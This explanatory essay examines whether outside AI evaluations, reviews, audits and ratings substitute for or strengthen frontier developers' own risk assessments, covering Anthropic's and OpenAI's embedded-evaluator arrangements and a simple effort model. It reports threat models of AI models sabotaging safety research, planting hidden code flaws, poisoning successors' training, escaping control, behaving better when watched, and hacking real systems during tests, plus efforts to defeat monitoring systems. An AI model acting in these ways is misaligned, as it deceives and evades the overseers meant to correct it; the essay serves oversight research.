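# Third-party ratings and audits as substitutes for AI developers' own risk assessment

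## What does it mean for an outside audit or rating to replace a developer's own risk assessment?

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it might act against the people who run it. A developer's own risk assessment is its work to find and estimate such dangers and decide whether they are acceptable. Outside assurance is any judgement of a developer's systems or practices by another body, from a nonprofit's technical tests to a grade in a public index.

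Calls for outside assurance multiplied in 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans in the United States alone. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory. On 29 September the White House released an accord that calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and hire outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an assessor and what independence requires. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance.

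An outside audit or rating substitutes for a developer's own risk assessment when the developer, or someone relying on the developer, does less assessment because the outside verdict exists. It complements the developer's assessment if it gives the developer more reason to do that assessment well. Telling which is happening requires knowing what the developer's assessment consists of.

### How a developer assesses its own systems

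Risk management in older industries follows a fairly settled order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes five stages: planning, which includes setting the criteria for acceptable risk; identifying what could go wrong; analysing how likely and severe it would be; evaluating the result against the criteria; and mitigating the risk until it is acceptable. AI developers set out their own version in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the process into two stages in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Developers first assess whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

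Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed example. Its 186 pages cover misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developer did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment follows the steps most explicitly.

Anthropic's risk assessment opens with a threat model, a description of how harm could come about. It considers a model that uses its access to an organisation's systems to exploit or tamper with those systems, or with the organisation's decisions, in ways that make serious harm more likely later. The company lists eight ways this could happen, including a model quietly doing poor work on safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of its successors, and copying itself out of the company's control. The assessment mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger internal system,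 Model 2.

The most important claim about capabilities and behaviour is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic has not observed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models and counts this as evidence that such misalignment is rare. This inference holds only if the models could not have hidden it. Tests can also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic reported less confidence about automated research than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered gains in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

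Anthropic then turns to safeguards, which are automated monitoring, isolated environments for training and testing, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block certain actions. For harm that staff could still reverse, the argument has four steps, each of which needs its own evidence: a model set on causing harm would probably try more than once, many of its attempts would be monitored, the monitors would flag at least one, and staff would then stop the model.

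The last piece of analysis is residual risk, the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. Anthropic separates misalignment it has already seen, unseen misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, and unseen misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. In simplified form, the argument treats the residual risk as a sum over these three types:

residual risk ≈ Σ (chance that the misalignment exists) × (harm it would do unchecked) × (chance that safeguards fail)

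Anthropic's argument that risk is low differs by type of misalignment. Misalignment that Anthropic has already observed certainly exists, so the argument relies on low expected harm and on safeguards. For pervasive unseen misalignment, Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to help, and the argument relies almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely. A reader who sees only the conclusion "low" cannot tell which argument supports it.

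Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" in February to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Someone still has to judge whether "low" is acceptable for a particular use. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily for software, training data and other engineering work, though the company had no plans to release it externally. Anthropic therefore also has a review process before internal deployment.

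### What outsiders examine, and what they claim

The company does some of the checking of this work itself. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a practice version of such a report for Anthropic alongside two reviews, one internal and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks. The August 2026 report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The internal review and Claude's comments are part of the developer's own risk assessment. Only METR's review was outside assurance, which comes in five main forms.

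| Form | What the outsider examines | What the outsider claims |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What a model can do or tends to do, through tests | The model did or did not show a capability or tendency under these conditions |
| External review | The reasoning and evidence in a developer's own risk assessment | The evidence does or does not support the developer's conclusion |
| Audit | A developer's claims or practices, against a stated standard, using non-public information | The developer does or does not meet the standard |
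| Certificate | The findings of an audit or inspection | The developer or system passes |
| Rating | Whatever evidence the rater can get, often public documents | The developer, system or security belongs at this point on a scale |

None of these outsiders claims that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the final judgement in a developer's own assessment. An auditor might come close if the standard it audits against included a limit on risk. But that standard could also be the developer's own safety framework, and then a pass means only that the company followed its own rules, however good or bad. Frontier AI often lacks a standard to audit against. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, so much of what people call AI auditing is probably evaluation or external review.

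After some people took METR for an auditor, the organisation stated that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. METR's evaluators test a model and report what it did. A customer who believes that they audited the model will assume that they also checked the company's practices against a standard and would have reported a failure, when nobody has done that work.

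External reviews can be misread in a similar way. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication and had a redaction right, meaning it could remove material from the review before publication, although it removed nothing. Negative verdicts also have limits. In an earlier review of the automated-research section of the February report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR was judging Anthropic's argument, and the risk itself could still have been very low.

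Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a related distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities produces new facts, while reviewing a risk report mostly involves facts that the company supplied. The two jobs require different skills, and Buck doubts that one organisation gains much by doing both. He also separates assessments that readers can check from those in which the assessor draws a public conclusion from private evidence. The second kind lets the company keep its evidence confidential, but readers have to trust the assessor that the evidence supports the conclusion.

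Ratings based on public information avoid that problem, but a low grade may reflect either weak practices or a lack of disclosure. AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little about it. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind found the scorecard less credible as a result. But if raters assumed the best about whatever companies didn't disclose, they would reward companies for hiding bad news.

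### Three kinds of substitution

Substitution is most direct when a company that has hired outside testers runs fewer tests itself, lets its own specialists go, or thinks less hard about threats the outsiders did not raise. Outside help does not always have this effect. A company without biosecurity experts may learn more by hiring some for a month than by improvising. The Frontier Model Forum calls this supplementation, and counts among its benefits that developers need not maintain "large standing teams across every possible risk domain". The saving is real, but over time the company may lose the staff who could judge the hired experts' work.

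A different kind of replacement occurs when boards, customers and investors who rely on the developer read the verdict instead of the evidence. This can happen even if the developer's own work is as thorough as before. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if major risks lay outside the scope. Reading only the verdict is often sensible, since few customers have time for 186 pages on catastrophic risk and none can inspect the private evidence behind them. It fails when the reader needs to know about something the assessor didn't examine.

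Substitution can also happen by law, if legislators accept a certificate as sufficient, so that a developer who holds one has met its duty whether or not it has assessed the danger itself. If they instead require an outside audit in addition to the developer's own assessment, the audit replaces nothing. One plan in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* is for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify models against specific claims or requirements. Whether such a plan leads to substitution depends on what the certificate excuses its holder from doing. The article warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

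These three kinds of replacement can occur separately. For example, a law may accept certificates while a cautious developer keeps testing as before, or a developer may cut back its own risk assessment without any customer noticing.

### What insiders and outsiders each know

Supporters of outside assurance often argue that companies should not assess the risks of their own models. A developer chooses the tests, sets the thresholds, interprets the results and earns money if the model is released. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted part of this reasoning in September 2026 when he proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access to a company's systems and staff as an employee. Krywko reports that the evaluators would also have the right to publish their findings.

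The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes and corporate governance. The Forum represents the companies being assessed, which have reasons to want the final judgement for themselves, but its argument is about knowledge and does not depend on their motives. One can accept that argument and still want outsiders to evaluate the developers' work. The harder disagreement is over whose judgement should prevail when a developer and an outside assessor reach different conclusions.

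Insiders can see how a system actually runs, which may differ from its documentation. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers were not running on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 until April 2026. An outsider who attacked the public version of the model could have found the classifiers working properly and had no reason to suspect the gap. Anthropic's staff had the access to find it but overlooked it for most of a year. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after disclosing the gap.

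Outside readers learned of this because Anthropic chose to publish it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomed how much alarming information the company disclosed without being required to, but judged this favourably only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers who have only a company's report cannot check whether it omits the worst.

Outside biosecurity specialists may recognise a dangerous use that AI researchers would miss, and some outside assessors can work with classified material that a company cannot see. Outsiders also review the developer's argument without having built it. The Frontier Model Forum lists flaws that reviewers look for, including circular arguments and treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The second flaw is a concern for any assessment that relies, as Anthropic's does, on the fact that nobody has observed misconduct.

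Insiders may be badly placed to observe their own models. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave a model the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the model tended to answer more cautiously and to reason at greater length and more critically. The effects were small on average, but they raise the possibility that a company's staff see slightly better behaviour than its customers do.

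Giving outsiders more documents would close only part of the gap. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and auditors mainly need access to people. But he also doubts Amodei's plan, because assessors who have a desk in the building and join the staff for drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

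## Who assesses frontier AI developers from outside, and on what terms?

In October 2026 Anthropic began hosting embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei had proposed, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations the following month. Government institutes, nonprofit testing groups and organisations that grade AI companies from a distance had started earlier. Apart from the graders, most of these outsiders need a developer's permission to see anything that isn't public. The terms of that permission largely determine what they can learn and report.

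### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are state bodies that test frontier models. CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) when the two worked together on testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They tested the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as how well its safeguards worked (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and they published their methods and findings together. The four areas did not include Anthropic's own reasoning about whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

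OpenAI has made similar arrangements. In its answers to a questionnaire published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it named both institutes among its outside testers and said it had given testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

Governments draw on the nonprofits too. METR partners with UK AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

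### Nonprofits and firms

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports that METR has published since March 2023 on the autonomous capabilities of models. METR produced twelve in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. Anyone can download those models, so METR did not need permission to test them, as it would for an unreleased model from Anthropic or OpenAI. METR accepts access and usage credits from companies but no payment.

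During 2026 METR moved from testing models towards examining the companies that run them. In February and March it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside those companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The access included raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR also tried to defeat the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. These tests were small. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's system, and one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's.

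Other assessors are more specialised. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which is known as scheming. The company Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, published a pilot review in July 2026 of the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February risk report. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. SecureBio is now reviewing the corresponding chapter of the August report.

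Accenture, a consulting firm, is the largest commercial entrant. Accenture and Faculty, its specialist AI business, will evaluate Anthropic's models, test their alignment and check their safeguards. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, and that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

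Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it, so by the time outsiders see it, a misaligned model could already have started running itself without permission inside the company or tampered with the training of its successor.

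Many dangers also depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. Testers with access only to a model cannot tell whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Apollo Research adds that models may recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the first two points hold regardless of who makes them.

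Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded work makes tests harder to repeat, since nobody outside the company can rerun them on an unreleased model.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to outsiders, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risk.

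Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, a workspace and the use of internal tools. 春夏冬 reports that their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. It says it withholds architectural details because evaluators also work with its competitors and architecture is rarely relevant to risk. When these details do matter, staff can share them with explicit approval. Anthropic has otherwise encouraged its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

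The six work under an enforceable contract that separates them from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Under its own strict rules, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026). As a result, most of METR's staff cannot check their colleagues' embedded work. Developers have some reason to insist on secrecy. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

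Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what information a narrow study needs, and evaluators need its approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator at the top level, has employee-like access and the same publication rights as the middle level. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in set categories, and Anthropic makes the final decision about what belongs in them. METR may state publicly what access it actually had and whether it thinks a removal was justified.

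In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how far AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering "any non-public information", which sounds much broader than a few set categories.

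METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Readers therefore lose more from the redactions, because they cannot test other interpretations themselves.

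In September, Amodei pledged "ongoing" access and compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. A government bank supervisor does not depend on the bank's goodwill. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to Anthropic socially. The later October terms limit Anthropic's control over publication, but they do not answer the objection about authority, since Anthropic itself describes the arrangement as voluntary.

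### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave it much more control over what assessors published. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's agreements with organisations that tested models before release. Assessors needed written approval before they published anything. Confidential information included their results from unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself, so an assessor who thought the terms had distorted the work would have needed OpenAI's consent to explain how. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it pointed to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that had appeared after such a review.

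Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI then published its priorities and principles for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two definitions they rest on. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and must state its assumptions and the remaining risk.

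OpenAI wants outsiders to examine whether the evidence supports its safety cases, whether staff followed the conditions in those cases, and whether its training methods reward deception. It also wants outsiders to attack its safeguards with some inside knowledge of how the safeguards work, and to test agents under realistic conditions. It expects several assessors to divide the work by expertise. The developer would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

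Under these principles, outside review starts from the developer's own assessment, because a safety case must exist before anyone can review it. The developer also decides which claims the case contains, so a weak case could lead outsiders away from the most serious problems. OpenAI tries to guard against this by asking assessors to challenge its assumptions and look for risks it has missed. Whether they can do so depends on the access each assessor negotiates.

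OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four assessors. Their tasks differ considerably. The details below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

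| Assessor | Question | Extent | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert their developer's control, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | Two reports, which also cover questions that Apollo could not assess |
| Goodfire | What do the internals of models show during training? | Interpretability researchers working inside OpenAI | Some findings as the work proceeds; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
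| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in training that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed? | At first, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | An assessment of that run, with a further one of OpenAI's monitoring planned |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | Six weeks from early December | One report, limited to released models |

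Assessors differ in how much control they have over scope. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and access it agreed with OpenAI. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage subversion and that no model has attempted it during internal use. Transluce may examine selected evaluations, a large number of transcripts, safety case documents and a handful of models. It can ask for more during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

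Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It has editorial control over its report and will disclose which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

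The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. Transluce will study at least one such model, but the public will learn only about models OpenAI has already released. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise from models used internally before release. If Transluce found such a problem, the board committee would know, but nobody outside the company could act on it.

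Apollo's agreement lets its team talk to OpenAI's researchers, but Apollo cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a monitor had failed for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and no log showed it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions. Apollo has the access to people that Chiodo thinks auditors need most, but it may not be able to publish what they tell it.

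Redaction is less one-sided than under the 2025 contracts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Readers will therefore know where evidence is missing and how much Apollo thinks it matters, although they still won't see the evidence itself.

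Goodfire's role is more like that of an additional research team than an outside assessor. Its work will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. OpenAI may well learn a great deal from the arrangement, but Goodfire's involvement is not a judgement on whether OpenAI's models are safe.

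NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz also sees it as a retreat from Altman's pledge, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them without being forced to. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the terms may become less restrictive.

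### When developers invite outsiders

Developers still mostly decide for themselves who assesses them and on what terms. Anthropic describes its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary, and can revise it whenever it chooses. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic had issued two other versions in the ten weeks before that. The August risk report lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including changes to the scope of redactions and to how the company governs and reviews its risk reports. Anthropic was open about these changes, but a company that writes the rules on outside review can also relax them before the next review is due.

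OpenAI's 2025 account describes outside tests as a supplement to the evaluations in its Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent policy. The account sets no threshold for requiring an outside assessment. OpenAI gives assessors deeper access when it thinks an evaluation needs it, for example to versions of a model that answer any request, however harmful.

The company also chooses the form that outside work takes. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI ran its own experiments to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. It asked outsiders to review the methods and results. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the major developers had the infrastructure or expertise to run such experiments. The argument is reasonable, and the assessors' comments led to changes in the experiments, but the assessors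 were still judging evidence that the developer had produced.

### Grading companies from a distance

Organisations that rate developers draw largely on what companies have made public, so they do not need an access agreement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index, and SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates how companies manage risk.

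Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) also invited each company to provide more information about its practices and policies for managing risks from advanced AI. A panel of independent experts considered the answers when evaluating the company's efforts. One question was whether the company had commissioned outside testing before release, from whom, and in which areas of risk. In response, OpenAI named the government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

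A good answer to the question about outside testing can improve a company's grade, but the panel mainly learns from it that the testing took place. OpenAI wrote that it reports outsiders' findings "where possible and relevant", so the panel may not see all of them. Someone who treats the grade and the tests as independent signs of safety would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores transparency more mechanically, one indicator at a time. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquired the data for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI had published a statement that the data came from public sources, partners, users and human trainers, but the scorers evidently wanted something more specific. Two people applying the same criteria should reach similar results, but a developer could raise its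 score by publishing more without changing how it assesses risk.

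## How can an outside check weaken or strengthen a developer's own work?

An outside check can change a developer's risk assessment before the outsider has found anything. Staff who expect METR or Apollo Research to examine a system may test it less thoroughly because the outsider will probably catch what they miss, or more thoroughly because they don't want the outsider to find problems they overlooked. The effect depends mostly on what the outsider examines and on the consequences of a bad finding for the company.

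### Ways an outside check can weaken the work

Suppose a company's biosecurity team has two weeks before a launch and must decide whether to run another round of tests. If outside specialists are about to attack the same safeguards, another round is less useful because the specialists may find the same problems. The team may be right to spend the time elsewhere. But people also try less hard at a shared task than they would alone, especially when nobody can tell who contributed what. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it is a less sensible reason for the team to do less.

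When a developer and an outside organisation share the work, it can become unclear who is responsible for what. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking abilities. One outside partner had built all the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. In such an arrangement, each company can assume that the other has checked the connection, though that may not be what happened here. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, places no direct obligations on outside assurance providers, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*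 (2025). The developer must define and document who is responsible for assessing its handling of systemic risks.

Staff who know what an auditor will look for may concentrate on that and neglect other risks. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that companies' internal auditors sometimes favour problems that are easy to measure. Critics accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue of promoting narrow work on fairness while drawing attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether the products worked. A frontier developer could refine the biological-weapons tests that every reviewer asks about and neglect a threat that no reviewer has a test for. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own measures and to change the scope when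 new issues emerge. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but this recommendation would make audits harder to prepare for.

A company may also lose expertise gradually, as hired specialists replace its permanent team. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that hired experts are effective only if they work smoothly with internal staff and understand the system's context. Someone inside the company still has to explain the system to them and ask the right questions. Replacing biosecurity staff who have been let go may take a year or more, far longer than running tests that were skipped.

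Managers can also use a favourable verdict to end an internal argument. An engineer who wants to delay a launch may have only a suspicion and a half-finished test, while the manager who wants to proceed has a report from a respected organisation. If the outside assessor never examined the suspected problem, the report doesn't resolve the engineer's concern, but the manager may win anyway. Companies also use favourable verdicts this way in public. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, which claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, as measured by a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. That claim did not address the legal actions over how Clearview had obtained its images of faces.

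Old audit findings are especially easy to misuse in this way. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding expire when those conditions change. The engineer could then at least show that the report no longer applied.

### Ways it can strengthen the work

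To convince an outsider that a system is safe, a company has to write down reasoning that its staff may never have spelled out. A safety case of the kind OpenAI describes must state its assumptions, and the person listing them may notice a bad one before the reviewer does. Outsiders who rerun a test from the written procedure may also find errors in how the company first ran it, or that a slight change to a prompt alters the result. Even collecting records for a reviewer can help. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its own search had missed, and only then found the fourth cybersecurity incident.

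A company that expects outside scrutiny also has reason to drop claims it cannot support. If a draft says that monitors cover all internal use of a model, and a reviewer is likely to ask for proof, the company can either weaken the sentence or extend the monitoring. Weakening the sentence leaves readers better informed, but only extending the monitoring makes anyone safer. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February risk report and updated its review in anticipation. Such a revision could reflect better risk assessment or just more careful wording.

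Safety staff may gain the most from outside scrutiny when their managers are ignoring them. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation campaigns. Such warnings are harder to suppress if an outsider will ask the same questions and can take the answers to the board. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards receive full, unredacted audit reports.

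Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reports that some guards at American nuclear plants felt so outgunned that they would probably run from a terrorist attack, and expected their colleagues to run too. Bunn argues that they would be much more likely to stand and fight if there were enough of them to win. Safety staff at an AI developer who expect to lose every argument about a launch may likewise stop arguing, and an outside ally could give them a reason to start again.

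### A small model of effort

A simple model shows how these effects can add up. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real company.

Suppose that a system has a dangerous flaw. The developer catches it with probability e, at a cost of k·e²/2, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. An outsider catches it independently with probability a. If both miss it, the developer expects to lose pL, where p is the chance that the flaw causes harm and L is what that harm would cost the developer. The developer chooses e to minimise its total expected cost:

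(1 − e)(1 − a)pL + k·e²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives

e = B(1 − a), where B = pL/k

The share of flaws that both parties miss is (1 − e)(1 − a). The table uses B = 0.8.

| Situation | Developer catches | Outsider catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 80% | – | 20% |
| Outsider catches half | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Outsider catches three quarters | 20% | 75% | 20% |
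| Developer believes the outsider catches 75%, but the true figure is 30% | 20% | 30% | 56% |
| Outsider examines the developer's assessment instead | 90% | – | 10% |

An outside evaluator who catches half of all flaws reduces the total number caught, because the developer responds by halving its own effort. The two together catch more than the developer did alone only if the evaluator catches more than 75% of flaws. Misplaced trust does the most damage, because the developer cuts its effort in reliance on an outside check that does not exist.

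In the second row, the developer's total expected cost still falls by a third, because the developer saves more on effort than it loses through extra missed flaws. It would therefore choose to have the check even though more flaws get through. People outside the company bear any harm that L leaves out, and they get nothing from the savings.

For other values of B between a half and one, the outsider has to catch more than 2 − 1/B of all flaws to improve on no check. If B is below a half, any outsider helps. For example, a careless developer with B = 0.4 misses 60% of flaws when working alone, but only 40% get through when an outsider catches half. In this model, outside checks are therefore most likely to backfire at the companies that would have been most careful without them.

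The last row describes a different job for the outsider, who no longer looks for flaws. With probability q, the outsider examines how well the developer carried out its own assessment, and the developer pays a penalty F if the work was poor. If the chance of poor work is 1 − e, the expected penalty is qF(1 − e), and the developer chooses

e = B + qF/k

When qF/k = 0.1, the developer catches 90% of flaws. The outsider's work now makes the developer's effort more valuable, not less necessary as in the earlier rows.

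### What drives the numbers

The bad results in the table depend on the assumption that a developer loses nothing when an outsider catches its mistake. In practice, the discovery might delay a launch, force the company to retrain a model or embarrass it in public. If the developer loses R from each discovery, it chooses e = B(1 − a) + aR/k. When R is as large as pL, the developer keeps its effort at 80%, and an outsider who catches half of all flaws cuts the share missed to 10%. The same is true if a law or the company's own safety framework fixes the amount of testing and someone enforces it. The original assumption is much closer to the truth when the finding is confidential and the company can quietly fix the flaw.

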